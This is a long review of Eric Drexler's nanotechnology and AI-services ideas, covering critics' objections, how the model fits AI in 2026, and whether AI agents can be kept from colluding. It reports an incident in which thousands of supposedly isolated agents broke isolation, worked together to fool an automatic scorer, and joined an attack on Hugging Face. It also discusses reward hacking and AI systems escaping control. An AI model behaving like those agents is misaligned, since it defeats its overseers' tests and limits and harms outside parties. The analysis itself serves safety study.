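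Trust remains difficult even if both sides understand the technology. Drexler suggested that a state that sees the benefits of mutual security should press its rival to accept them. He preferred warnings to threats, a distinction he took from the economist Thomas Schelling. A state makes a threat when it promises punishment, and a warning when it describes what will happen anyway, such as the growing danger of an uncontrolled arms race.

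He also argued that a rival who understands mutual security and still refuses it may have hostile intentions, so the first state would naturally arm itself further. But the rival might doubt that the defences would work. Drexler had written two weeks earlier that one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other, and the pressure he recommended could look that way too.

### Does the argument still need APM?

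In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler (2024) told readers that they could largely set aside the prospects for nanotechnology, because robotics, greater production capacity and automated research all lead in the same direction, with broadly similar implications. "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary," he wrote. His argument depends on what he calls general implementation capacity, people's ability to design, build, deploy and adapt complex systems on a large scale.

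The illustration above partly supports him. With logarithmic utility, tenfold growth lowers the highest risk at which an attack is worthwhile from 50 to 19 per cent, and a further hundredfold increase lowers it only to 8 per cent. If ordinary automation can multiply output by ten within leaders' planning period, APM adds fairly little to the incentive for peace.

Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) would still matter for the size of the gains. In the 2024 essay, Drexler gave thousandfold growth as an example without deriving it. For APM, he could use the speed of the machinery to estimate how long a factory would need to make the parts for another factory. He has not made a similar calculation in these essays for robots that work with ordinary materials. AI gives his argument a source of abundance that people can already see developing, but its eventual scale is less clear than the thousandfold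 example suggests.

### Where APM stands

Open Philanthropy looked into atomically precise manufacturing (APM) in 2014 and 2015, mainly through conversations with five people, including Drexler. It found little consensus on whether APM was feasible, how to develop it or when it might arrive. The interviewees generally thought some form of APM was plausible in principle. But the physicist Philip Moriarty thought it would work only with a limited range of materials, and another physicist, Richard Jones, doubted that soft, biological machinery could lead to hard machinery.

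Phoenix shared Drexler's view that a well-funded effort with an agreed route might succeed within a decade, but the other three thought APM powerful enough to change society would take longer. In January 2015 Drexler said he did not expect advanced factories within ten years. Nobody organised an effort on the scale he wanted, and no such factory was built in those ten years.

Work aimed directly at APM had very little money. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had an income of $2,194 in 2013, while the US budget for 2015 provided over $1.5 billion for nanotechnology in general. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field. Open Philanthropy was unsure whether faster progress would be desirable, given the risk from weapons.

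The clearest progress since then has come from AI. Drexler's 1981 plan began with designing proteins that fold predictably, which proved very difficult. He thinks that AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and newer programs that design proteins have largely removed that obstacle. He wrote that AI had reopened the path to atomically precise manufacturing (APM) after 40 years of disappointing progress. Protein design is only the first step of his plan, and he expected several more generations of materials and devices before advanced factories.

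One problem is that the early machines would be too imprecise. Drexler's proposed molecular 3D printer would position building blocks to within about a nanometre, but a mature factory would have to guide reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres. Thermal jitter falls with the square root of stiffness, so making the machine ten times more precise through stiffness alone would require a structure about a hundred times stiffer.

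The machines would also have to stop relying on water, which carries molecules to where they react and turns them until they fit. Drexler said in 2015 that he had not written extensively about this step. He suggested adding mechanical transport while the machines still worked in water, so that random motion would still turn the molecules the right way round. The machines would then use less liquid as the machinery improved. Jones doubted this part of the route, and nobody has shown that it works.

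Around October 2024 Drexler launched MSEP.one, open-source software meant to encourage better designs for APM. In *Drexler's Nanotech Software* (2024), Bayesian Investor, who had also reviewed the QNR proposal, reported that people with professional game-design experience had written the software. Bayesian Investor considered contributing but was leaning against it, because persuading investors would mean outlining a path to commercial nanotechnology by the early 2030s, and that might bring the technology before people could prepare for it.

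This kind of software can help engineers find and compare designs, but it can't replace the experiments that the National Research Council called for in 2006. Nobody has yet demonstrated a protein machine that builds a more capable successor, a dry machine that reliably performs a wide range of reactions, or a molecular factory that makes anything large enough to hold.

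## What did AI safety researchers object to, and what are the replies?

Most of Drexler's critics agreed with him that useful AI services would arrive before an AGI agent. But some objected to his forecast that services would stay competitive with agents, some to his claim that services would be safer, and some to his recommendation that developers and safety researchers base their plans on services.

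The main reviews appeared in 2019. Shah (2019), an AI safety researcher, summarised the report in a post of the same title on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with rationalists, and a long debate followed in the comments. Four days later, Ngo (2019) published *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, which drew on several conversations with Drexler. Ngo's main objection was that a powerful service is hard to make safe, while weak services are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

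### Agents need less supervision

Before Drexler's report came out, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people would not settle for AI that only gives advice. A tool AI, in Gwern's sense, answers questions or makes predictions, while people approve and carry out every action. An agent AI acts on its own. Gwern expected customers to prefer agents because they want results. A driver, for example, wants directions only in order to arrive.

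Gwern also pointed out that human supervision takes time, and that removing it saves a larger share of the total time as the AI improves. Suppose an AI system spends ten hours on a job and a person spends one hour checking it. Dropping the check saves 9 per cent of the time. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, its work takes six minutes but the check still takes an hour, so dropping the check makes the whole process 11 times faster.

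Human checking can also stop being useful. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first the human players improved on the programs' choices, but from about 2007 human mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games.

Ngo applied the same reasoning to companies. He argued that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI system's strategy or on the way another system carries it out. The company might then combine its narrow systems into one and tell that system to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. In *Summary of Eric Drexler’s work on reframing AI safety*, Baumann (2020) was also "fairly sceptical" that people could keep control of strategy without becoming less competitive.

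This objection is to the forecast, but it also weakens the recommendation, because developers who follow the recommendation might lose to those who don't. Drexler had replied in the report that people can delegate fast tactical decisions and keep the slower strategic ones. In *Drexler on AI Risk*, Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, tested that reply on the example of searching for a cancer cure. He guessed that having people check each part of the work might delay a cure by hours or by months, and that most people would accept the delay to reduce the risk. He couldn't think of a realistic case in which the delay would create a strong incentive to use an agent, although the cancer example came close enough to unsettle him.

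Drexler can also answer much of Gwern's economic argument by noting that a service is allowed to act. A self-driving car, for example, is a service that takes the passenger to the destination. Gwern misses this difference in a reading list that describes Drexler as arguing that narrow tool AI will win economically. But the reply works only when people can set the limits of a task in advance. It doesn't help when human judgement is what slows the task down, and Drexler wanted to keep human judgement in strategy, where the stakes are highest.

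Gwern also argued that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a system must find the temperature at which a material fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing temperatures at random takes on the order of 1,000 tests, but choosing each test to halve the remaining range takes only ten, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In general, for an error of ε, the number of tests falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

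This argument is good against AI that never chooses anything but weak against services, because choosing the next test is a bounded task that ends when the system has found the temperature. Drexler's account of R&D automation already included systems that make such choices.

### Training one general system

Drexler expected developers to build general ability out of separate parts, but Shah thought trends in deep learning suggested otherwise. In computer vision and language processing, systems that learned a whole task "end to end" had beaten systems engineers had divided into stages, and robotics seemed to be following. Shah accepted that services would come first, because structured systems need less computing power, but he expected a single general system to outperform the services at most tasks once developers could build one.

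Ngo gave two further reasons. The first is that people use many of the same mental faculties for different jobs, so if AI services also need similar abilities, one system with all of them would be more efficient. The second is that services whose roles and connections people can understand would be uncompetitive, because people aren't clever enough to work out the best way to divide up thinking. A training process that can organise the system in any way should do better.

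The objection to Drexler's forecast also weakens his safety claim. He wanted people to be able to monitor what passes between services even when they can't understand what happens inside one, but a single large system gives them fewer exchanges to monitor.

Drexler replied in emails that Shah published with his permission. He thought the belief that agents would be more integrated, flexible or efficient came from "an illusion of simplicity", which people create by putting the machinery in a box they can't see into. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks an agent would be simple to design, but it doesn't answer Shah's evidence, because in end-to-end training nobody has to design the machinery. In 2023 Drexler conceded that large language models, which combine many abilities in one system, had significantly weakened his argument from complexity, though he didn't think they had refuted it.

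The economist Robin Hanson offered a different defence in *How lumpy AI services?* (2019), comparing the critics with Marx and Engels, who expected capitalism to produce a few enormous firms. Economists have since studied why firms make some things themselves and buy others. Doing an activity in-house is better when it needs close coordination with the firm's main decisions, or when it is hard to write a useful contract with a supplier. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient, and most scholars no longer expect unregulated firms to become huge.

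In Hanson's terms, the critics expected AI services to be "lumpy", with each one doing a wide range of tasks because splitting it up would be too inefficient. He thought they were repeating an old mistake about firms, and another about how easy it is to build large software systems with little structure. He added that even the best machine learning systems of the time had a lot of structure.

Hanson's comparison is a good reason not to assume that one system will do everything, but it doesn't show how large each system will be. His own rule, that close coordination is a reason to keep work inside a firm, might even favour the critics, because parts of a neural network that train together coordinate far more closely than any group of employees.

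Services could also be separate products and still train together. A commenter on Shah's summary imagined one language service that supplies an auto-correct program, a translator and several text classifiers. Each would send back information about its errors, which would improve the shared service for all of them. Shah agreed that the choice isn't all or nothing, but he expected the shared part to become harder for people to interpret.

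McCluskey proposed testing Drexler's claim about modularity by counting the independently trained modules in a self-driving car's main driving software. More than ten would support the claim, and fewer would count against it. McCluskey searched briefly and found no clear answer.

After the emails, Shah separated two questions. The first is whether advanced systems will be modular and transparent or integrated and opaque, and he still disagreed with Drexler about this. The second is whether the opaque systems will have long-term goals. He thought it reasonable to predict that they would specialise in bounded tasks and not search broadly for long-term plans. So part of Drexler's safety claim could hold even if he is wrong about how developers will build AI.

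### Tasks that don't divide

Ngo's example of an indivisible task was the essay he was writing. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and reading and kept revising as he wrote. He also drew on a wide range of background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote about them.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander worried about tasks with few past examples. *Book Review* (Alexander, 2019) gives the example of planning a defence against nuclear attack, where developers can't train a system on thousands of previous nuclear wars. People handle such problems with common sense, which they presumably have because they know a little about thousands of subjects.

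According to Alexander, Drexler agreed that these tasks might need new kinds of AI, with fairly complete models of the world and the ability to learn as they go, but still called the result a service. In emails to Shah, he similarly described flexible computing as simply useful for a bounded task, however far ahead the system has to plan and however much it has to know. A planner's task can be bounded even if its plan covers ten years, because the task ends when the planner hands over the plan. A bounded task also doesn't have to split into smaller ones.

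As a forecast, the model can therefore cover open-ended problems. But the planner in this reply is a very powerful service, the kind Ngo thought hard to make safe. He complained that a fuzzy idea of a "service" had replaced a fuzzy idea of AGI. He thought the new idea made sense for the AI of 2019 but might not for much stronger systems. McCluskey similarly found it much harder to classify a program that remembers things between commands than one that takes a command, returns a result and goes back to its earlier state, which clearly has a narrow goal.

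Shah hoped that hard problems could be divided into easier ones after all. Iterated amplification, a proposed training method, has a system break a question into smaller and smaller questions until each is easy enough to answer directly. Whether every important problem can be divided this way is an open question.

Wei Dai, a regular writer on AI safety, challenged Shah on this in the comments. He thought Drexler had focused on people misusing AI and said too little about how AI could make human failings worse by default. Shah suggested services that would point out people's blind spots or predict how disruptive a new technology would be. Dai asked how anyone would build a service that made such predictions, since there is little past data to train it on and a general reasoner good enough for the job would already have helped to create dangerous technologies. Shah said he didn't have a detailed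 answer.

Dai concluded, and Shah agreed, that the services most important for safety might arrive after simpler services that anyone could misuse. Drexler argues that every task can become a service, but this doesn't establish the order in which services will arrive, so the problem remains.

### Joining a planner to an executor

Dai also asked what would stop someone from connecting a planning service to a service that carries out plans, then giving both access to the internet. Each would have a bounded task, but if the owner asked for a cure for cancer, the planner might produce a plan that would wipe out humanity and deceive anyone who might interfere. A person who read the plan would reject it, but Dai imagined someone in a hurry removing the human review and having the planner write its plans directly for the other service.

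This is an objection to the safety claim, and Shah gave the fullest reply. He thought Drexler would not call the combination an AGI agent, because nobody has trained it as a whole to pursue one long-term goal. Its owner can still change the request, read the plans and compare them with a model of human approval. The dangerous aims would belong to the plan rather than the planner, which Shah felt made them easier to deal with, though he admitted that he couldn't really say why. His reply shows how a careful owner could use the combination safely, but Dai's example was about a careless owner.

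Ngo thought a similar danger could arise without any carelessness. A large collection of services needs an overseer to choose and combine them for each new job. The overseer would need superhuman planning ability and broad knowledge, and its training would have to cover long periods for it to learn to carry out complex plans. If it developed goals of its own, it could use every other service to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, but that raises the earlier question of whether a divided system can compete.

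Drexler had conceded in his report that services might combine into something like an agent. The best available reply is to restrict who can use the most powerful services. McCluskey read section 27 of the report as giving senior decision-makers access to strong planning services, which they would probably keep from everyone else. He thought the public could safely combine a robot car, a translator, an aircraft designer and a theorem prover, but he wanted a better argument than "I spent a few minutes looking for risks". Restricting access could work, but safety would then depend on the people in charge rather than on the design of the services.

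A reader of McCluskey's review questioned Drexler's use of game theory. Drexler had written that rational agents may fail to reach an outcome that would be better for all of them. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both do worse than if they had cooperated. The reader asked whether his claim holds for agents that follow functional decision theory, which takes into account that another agent using the same reasoning will make the same choice. Two identical agents of this kind would cooperate. If many services are copies of one model, they might therefore collude more easily than Drexler's argument suggests, though they would still need a reason to.

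### Goals that arise in training

Drexler had answered worries about reinforcement learning by pointing out that a trained system can do its job without learning further. Shah thought this didn't address the worry. A system with fixed parameters might still plan while in use, especially if it can store information in external memory. Training might also have produced an "inner optimiser", a system that pursues a goal its developers didn't choose. Shah didn't know what Drexler thought about that possibility.

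Alexander raised a similar doubt. Developers might produce a general reasoner by training it in simulated worlds, much as the Go program AlphaGo improved by playing against itself. Such training resembles human evolution, so it might produce agent-like drives. If agents were easier to train than services, they could appear first, perhaps before their developers noticed what they had built.

Both objections apply to the safety claim, and Alexander's also affects the forecast. Drexler's general reply, in section 8 of his report, was that strong optimisation removes any activity that doesn't help with the task. Shah defended a version of this in the comments, arguing that a system that tried to escape its developers' control would be bad at it at first, the attempt wouldn't help with its task, and training would discourage it from trying again.

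Another commenter, Donald Hobson, objected that this describes only systems that learn by small steps of trial and error, and that a more capable planner might carry out a complicated plan correctly the first time. A third commenter pointed out that a Go program could probably become far better than any human without ever trying to seize more computers, and asked how open-ended a task could be before that stopped being true. Nobody in the discussion knew the answer. The reply is fairly convincing for Go and translation, but much less so for a general planner.

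### Somebody will build an agent anyway

Drexler agreed with this point, so the objection is to his plan of using services for defence and to the recommendation that follows from it.

In section 32, Drexler wrote of "unopposed preparation", a period when responsible people could build these defences before any hostile agent existed. Dai asked where this period would come from. If services can help with any task, somebody could ask them to help build an agent as soon as they were good enough. The best explanation Dai could find in the report was that agents, unlike services, need conceptual breakthroughs.

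Shah added his own argument that existing methods produced systems that optimise over a limited period, and that it was unclear how to use them to build one with very long-term goals. But he agreed that the delay was an important crux and that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to convince everyone.

McCluskey thought one of the weakest parts of the analysis was the related assumption that responsible organisations would develop these services well before anyone else could build equally powerful AI. Section 40 of Drexler's report makes this harder to believe, because if existing supercomputers already have about as much raw computing power as a brain, the cost of hardware may not keep out smaller and more reckless groups. Another reader worried that a government might discover a better kind of computer, keep it secret, and be the only one able to run the most powerful services.

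Drexler expected people to build agents largely because they wanted to achieve AGI for its own sake. Critics have since stressed a commercial motive. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes AI companies' efforts to build agents to user demand. If that is right, the pressure to build agents will continue even if enthusiasm for AGI fades.

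Ngo concluded that technical researchers should keep studying agents even if services came first, because he thought that agents would eventually overtake services and that people are too bad at global coordination to prevent it. He also argued that a modest reduction in a large risk can do more good than nearly eliminating a smaller one, since cutting a 50 per cent risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5 per cent risk by nine-tenths removes only 4.5.

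The figures are only an illustration, and Ngo was less confident of this conclusion than of his others. The calculation also treats the two risks as separate, but Drexler wanted to use services to defend against agents, so research that makes services more trustworthy could also reduce the larger risk.

A commenter on Shah's summary offered another defence of the recommendation, arguing that work on bounded services takes money and researchers away from unbounded agents. This might delay agents even if they would eventually outcompete services. The argument depends on progress in services not speeding up progress in agents, but Drexler himself had argued that the two use much of the same technology. Shah had no strong opinion. He expected unified agents to perform better, but didn't think this was a reason not to pursue services.

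### What the critics accepted

The critics gave Drexler much credit. Ngo broadly sympathized with the claim that services would replace people at most intellectually difficult jobs well before a single superhuman AGI existed. For example, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to do most of their work, without understanding the law as they do. Ngo also thought Drexler's model forced researchers to be specific about what people would use AGI for. He valued the model more as a research agenda than as a forecast.

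McCluskey was about 50 per cent confident that the services model, together with normal vigilance by developers, would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe from AI. He also thought the model could help warn experts of danger. If developers found that they had to give their systems broad goals to compete, experts would know that the risk was high and that something was wrong with the model. Baumann liked Drexler's willingness to question basic assumptions but wanted much more uncertainty about what AI would be like. He was working from a 2017 version, and he wrote his summary of it that year and posted the summary in 2020.

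Alexander described the clearest change of mind, saying that Drexler's position now seemed to him "kind of common sense". He worried that he had thought of none of it when he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. When he asked his readers about earlier versions of the idea, they mentioned Hanson's arguments for a world of many AIs and the older debate about tool AI. He decided that Drexler's thesis more or less combined the two. Several people who read the review in advance still thought Bostrom was right, and Alexander did not choose a side.

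### How influential was it?

Sandberg calls *Reframing Superintelligence* influential in his history, which is also FHI's final report. That is the institute's assessment of its own work, but some outside evidence supports it.

Before the report was public, a draft circulated semi-privately, and Dai wrote that it was one of the documents he had been answering in three of his posts on AI safety. After publication, a LessWrong moderator featured Shah's summary and called the report one of the most interesting things written on AI alignment in the past year, though he disagreed with large parts of it. Another reader later credited Drexler with making concrete the intuitions that many people already relied on. This reader thought the intuitions were a poor guide to AGI but that the discussion had benefited.

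Some writers also used the model as a starting point. Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, a paper for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, considered what the model would mean for the field's priorities. The EA Forum has a topic entry on the model, *Comprehensive AI Services*, and its bibliography includes Shah's summary.

The report was hard to read, which probably limited its reach. Shah read it three or four times before writing his summary because he had so much trouble understanding it. Alexander complained that its claims "start sounding the same after a while". Even *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, an admiring piece by someone who had followed Drexler's writing on the subject for more than a decade, describes it as tricky and sometimes frustrating.

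Nearly all of this evidence comes from the rationalist and effective altruist communities, where many of the writers read and answered one another. It supports calling the report influential in their debates about AI risk. It is much weaker evidence that Drexler changed what AI companies chose to build, since they were already selling services when he wrote.

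## How well does the services model describe AI in 2026?

In 2023, Drexler reviewed 28 of the 40 sections of his *Reframing Superintelligence*. He concluded that the abstract model fitted the AI of the day quite well, although large language models had turned out very differently from anything he had expected. He left out the other 12 sections, including those on engineering design, strategic decisions and defence against hostile agents, as outside his focus or too broad to summarise.

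Several of Drexler's 2019 arguments had held up. Developers still trained a model and then released a fixed version, and language models had learned a great deal about the world without acting in it. They could also predict what people would approve of, as he had proposed. He thought it was too early to judge his argument that people could oversee very fast AI research, because no such research had happened yet.

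Other evidence worried him. A language model has no fixed goal, but someone can prompt it to play almost any character, including one that plans to conquer the world. Drexler still held that great intelligence need not come with broad goals, but he called this development "far from reassuring". Language models were also evidence that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought.

Authors tend to judge their own models generously, and Drexler's services model is hard to contradict because it allows AI systems of any internal design. His narrower claims are easier to check.

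### AI that helps to build AI

Drexler expected AI to advance through the automation of research tasks, without any system rewriting itself. In 2023 his best examples were language models that generated training data for other models or judged those models' answers during training.

By 2026 the evidence was much stronger. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The same month OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set OpenAI's research priorities.

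Both companies were reporting on their own products, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. According to Help Net Security's account of OpenAI's announcement, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

Anthropic's percentage is also a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervising AI takes time.

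Drexler's most successful forecast was about how AI would help improve AI. People use one version of a model to help build the next, and the working version doesn't have to change itself. *Orchestrating Intelligence* (Drexler, 2025) suggests that "RSI", usually short for recursive self-improvement, should stand for "Recursive Systems Improvement", which describes the process well. But Drexler had imagined many specialised tools sharing the work, and Anthropic uses a general model for much of it. A general model that leads research on its own successor also looks much like the machine I. J. Good described in 1965, so the evidence doesn't clearly favour Drexler's account over Good's.

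### One general model or many specialists?

Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises the 2019 report for neglecting "foundation models", the broadly trained models that companies now adapt to many jobs through further training or only written instructions. Drexler admitted in 2023 that he hadn't foreseen this, but argued that general ability makes narrow roles easier to fill.

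In his newsletter *Import AI 441* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described how one general system, Claude, built a search system for his archive of past issues at his request. In less than an hour, Claude copied the site, downloaded the software it needed, turned the text into vectors, and built the search system and its interface. Clark wrote that a year earlier it could do such things separately but couldn't chain them together. In Drexler's 2019 model, a different service might have handled each stage.

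Drexler still expected specialists to gain ground, for economic reasons. Developers usually train a larger model on proportionately more data, so the cost of training rises with the square of the model's size. The budget for one very large model could therefore pay for many smaller ones:

| Models for the same training cost | Parameters in each | Parameters in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 billion | 500 billion |
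| 100 | 50 billion | 5 trillion |
| 10,000 | 5 billion | 50 trillion |

The arithmetic is right, but the totals overstate how much more knowledge the specialist models would hold, because each needs the same basics, such as grammar and common sense. If the basics took up half of every 50-billion-parameter model, the hundred models together would hold about five times as much distinct knowledge as the large one, not ten times.

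Drexler recognised that somebody has to choose specialised models' data, test them and coordinate their work. He wrote that training one model on everything had proved "unexpectedly powerful", and that companies found capital cheaper than experts' time. He expected AI to reduce the work specialised models require by helping doctors or materials scientists build their own, and by directing the finished models.

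Drexler's best example was Biomni, a biomedical system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Biomni shows a general model delegating work, but only some of those resources contain AI. His evidence that the whole industry was moving this way was much weaker. It was a footnote of AI-written figures that he hadn't checked and told readers not to cite as facts.

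The claim failed as a forecast of how developers would build AI services. Drexler has since argued that generality is itself a specialised role, with large models coordinating smaller ones. That may describe some systems well, but if a model that can do nearly anything counts as a specialist, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the claim.

Drexler's recommendation to build systems from separate parts with limited tasks has done better. Developers often connect a general model to narrow tools, as in Biomni, although they haven't divided up the model itself.

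### Intelligence as a resource

In a series of essays that began in 2024, Drexler summed up his view in the slogan that intelligence is a resource, not an entity. *Why intelligence isn't a thing* pointed out that people can copy a model, run it on thousands of machines, combine it with other models and update it with data from many sources. Drexler saw this as a pool of resources and saw no sign that it would become a single being.

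*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay Drexler had published by January 2026, explains why such a pool need not have a will of its own. Animals that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants, so every mind people had known before AI had a drive to survive. Developers select AI models for how well they perform tasks, so a model can reason about survival without being organised around it. Drexler admitted that the title of his earlier essay on the subject, "Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything", left out important qualifiers. He accepted that a system with a persistent, unbounded goal would tend to seek resources and protect itself, but thought this depended on its design, not its intelligence.

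If Drexler is right, developers can choose how to organise AI without having to overcome a built-in drive in the AI to resist them. His slogan therefore has practical content, although one reader, commenting on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, understandably dismissed an essay in the series as mostly "vague big metaphors".

The services model is weakest on what training selects for. A model that persists when it meets an obstacle, or gets round a rule, may score higher than one that stops. Training could then favour those habits even though nobody wanted them and survival was never the objective. Drexler lists reward hacking, in which a system earns its score without doing the intended job, among the real risks, and treats it as a solvable engineering problem.

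Clark found much of this sensible. He credited Drexler with seeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of services, and he agreed that people should build institutions to direct it. His praise supports the description of AI as services but doesn't show that the institutions would work.

### Do people want agents?

Drexler's model always included agents with limited tasks, so his claim that AGI agents offer "no compelling value" was not a prediction that nobody would want agents. He expected someone to build AGI agents even though he thought them unnecessary. In *Why intelligence isn't a thing* he argued again that powerful agents have "surprisingly small" value, because other ways of organising AI are just as capable and easier to manage.

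There is clearly some demand for AI that works for hours without supervision. Clark described starting several research agents before a dawn hike. While he walked, they read thousands of papers and produced reports that he thought would have taken him about a week each. His colleagues at Anthropic were also learning to manage what he called "a fleet of minds". His account shows why a busy person would pay for these agents, though he helps run a company that sells them, and one enthusiast's experience can't establish how large the market is.

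Most of what Clark described fits Drexler's idea of a bounded task, because each job ended with a report and Clark chose the next one. Drexler similarly wrote in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that "agentic" systems organise work around tasks and don't pursue goals of their own. But Clark also planned to build "lieutenant agents" that would hand out work while he slept, and he expected his agents to rely more and more on a general impression of his goals. An assistant that chooses its own tasks indefinitely, based on what it thinks its owner wants, would be much closer to an AGI agent.

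A reader of Drexler's 2023 review pointed out that his argument had overlooked people who would pay a great deal for an agent that makes money for them in any way it can, with almost no supervision. Services may provide everything the productive economy needs and still not satisfy these people.

Language models have also changed the cost of building an agent. Drexler had argued that an AGI agent would be harder to build than a set of services. But if a company already owns a general model, turning it into an agent may cost relatively little, so the agent doesn't have to be worth much more than the services to justify building it.

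The popularity of agents refutes the claim that there is little demand for them, which critics might reasonably have taken from Drexler's report. But the agents people use mostly have bounded tasks, so their popularity doesn't refute what he wrote about AGI agents. In 2023 he complained that research groups still aspired to build unitary superintelligent agents while warning of their dangers, so leading developers had heard his recommendation, or something like it, and not followed it.

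### Can collusion readily be avoided?

Section 20 of the 2019 report concerns oracles, a term for AI systems that only answer questions. Drexler argued that people could get trustworthy answers from oracles they don't trust, by having them compete and criticise one another. The obvious danger is that the oracles would collude. He listed five conditions that make this difficult, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) added a sixth, the limit on communication:

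1. A large number of systems would have to take part.
2. The collusion fails unless all of them cooperate.
3. The systems have different histories and opposing objectives.
4. Information flows between them only through limited channels.
5. Each makes a single decision, without seeing most of what the others do.
6. They don't share knowledge of their circumstances.

Drexler thought practical designs would tend to meet these conditions anyway, because rival systems produce better answers, critics catch mistakes, and a fixed model can start each problem with no memory of the last one.

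The first two conditions depend on each other. If each system has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing a plot, a plot among ten systems has a 90 per cent chance of staying secret, one among 100 systems has a 37 per cent chance, and one among 1,000 has only a 0.004 per cent chance. But if the plot can go ahead without every system's help, adding systems may make it more likely. If each system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a forbidden way to communicate, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 1,000 systems will find it, and at least one of 10,000 almost certainly will.

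Some readers had doubts even about the ideal case. A critic on LessWrong agreed that in some groups of 20 superintelligences one would betray the rest, but questioned whether this would help humanity. Another reader found Drexler's argument convincing for large, carefully designed groups, but expected two unconstrained superintelligent systems to collude.

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents cooperated against their developer's wishes. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they worked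 together on ways to fool the automatic scorer. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

The incident would count heavily against section 20 if the agents had met Drexler's conditions. They met very few of them:

| Condition | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|
| Many must take part | Many did, but the attack didn't need all of them |
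| One refusal is enough to stop it | No. At least one agent refused, and the attack went ahead |
| Different histories and opposing objectives | Mostly no. One model was behind most of the activity, and the agents wanted to pass the same test |
| Limited communication | OpenAI intended this, but the isolation failed |
| Single decisions, mostly unseen by others | No. The cooperation lasted for days, and agents could read one another's messages |
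| No shared knowledge of circumstances | No. They told one another what they had learned about the test |

The LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* describes an agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. Summarising the findings, Greenblatt (2026) estimated that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity. Unlike oracles, which only answer questions, the agents could also act on other computers.

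The incident doesn't refute Drexler's claim that engineers can prevent collusion, but it casts some doubt on whether they can do so "readily". He called the conditions that encourage collusion "neither necessary nor desirable", but they may still be convenient. Running many copies of a model on similar tasks, with shared equipment, is a natural way to conduct a large test, and it produced most of those conditions without anybody intending it.

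The agents' willingness to make sacrifices is a more serious problem for Drexler's reasoning. Some risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to get information for the group. In his 2025 essay, Drexler asked what would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested AI. Incentives to break ranks have less effect on an agent that will give up its own score for the others. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, called the communication and selflessness the scariest part of the incident and wrote that he now worried much more about humans losing a conflict with machines.

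The attack also weakens Drexler's claim, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, that bounded tasks don't produce the intermediate goals that make open-ended agents dangerous. Each agent had a test to pass and nothing to gain after passing it, but agents with impossible tasks still had reason to seek information, access and allies. Drexler could fairly answer that his bounded tasks also limit a system's scope of action, and that OpenAI's limits had failed. In that case, the safety comes from enforcing the limits, and a small goal contributes much less than he suggested.

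Drexler anticipated the incident quite well in one part of the 2019 report, where he warned that separate systems might begin to behave like an agent with goals nobody chose and asked for research on how this could happen. According to Wijk and colleagues, one of OpenAI's agents sent out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of their work on to still others. This resembles the division of labour in Drexler's open agency model, except that no person chose the plan.

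The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, and for much of the analysis they relied on AI agents that they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report. These limits cast more doubt on the finer details than on the main finding that agents OpenAI meant to isolate had cooperated on a large scale.

Drexler's forecast that practical designs would naturally discourage collusion was wrong in this case. His recommendation to give agents opposing roles and draw them from many different models remains largely untested, because OpenAI had done neither. A fair test would do both, give some of the agents a reason to collude, and measure how often the others exposed them.

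## Did his nanotechnology reputation help or hinder his AI work?

When Drexler moved into AI, futurists admired him as the founder of molecular nanotechnology, but prominent chemists had called his machines impossible, and his forecasts of when they would arrive were proving wrong. Few people have written that his nanotechnology work affected how willing they were to believe him about AI, so most of the evidence concerns who listened to him and how they introduced him. That evidence suggests his reputation helped him with some audiences and hindered him with others.

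### The Future of Humanity Institute

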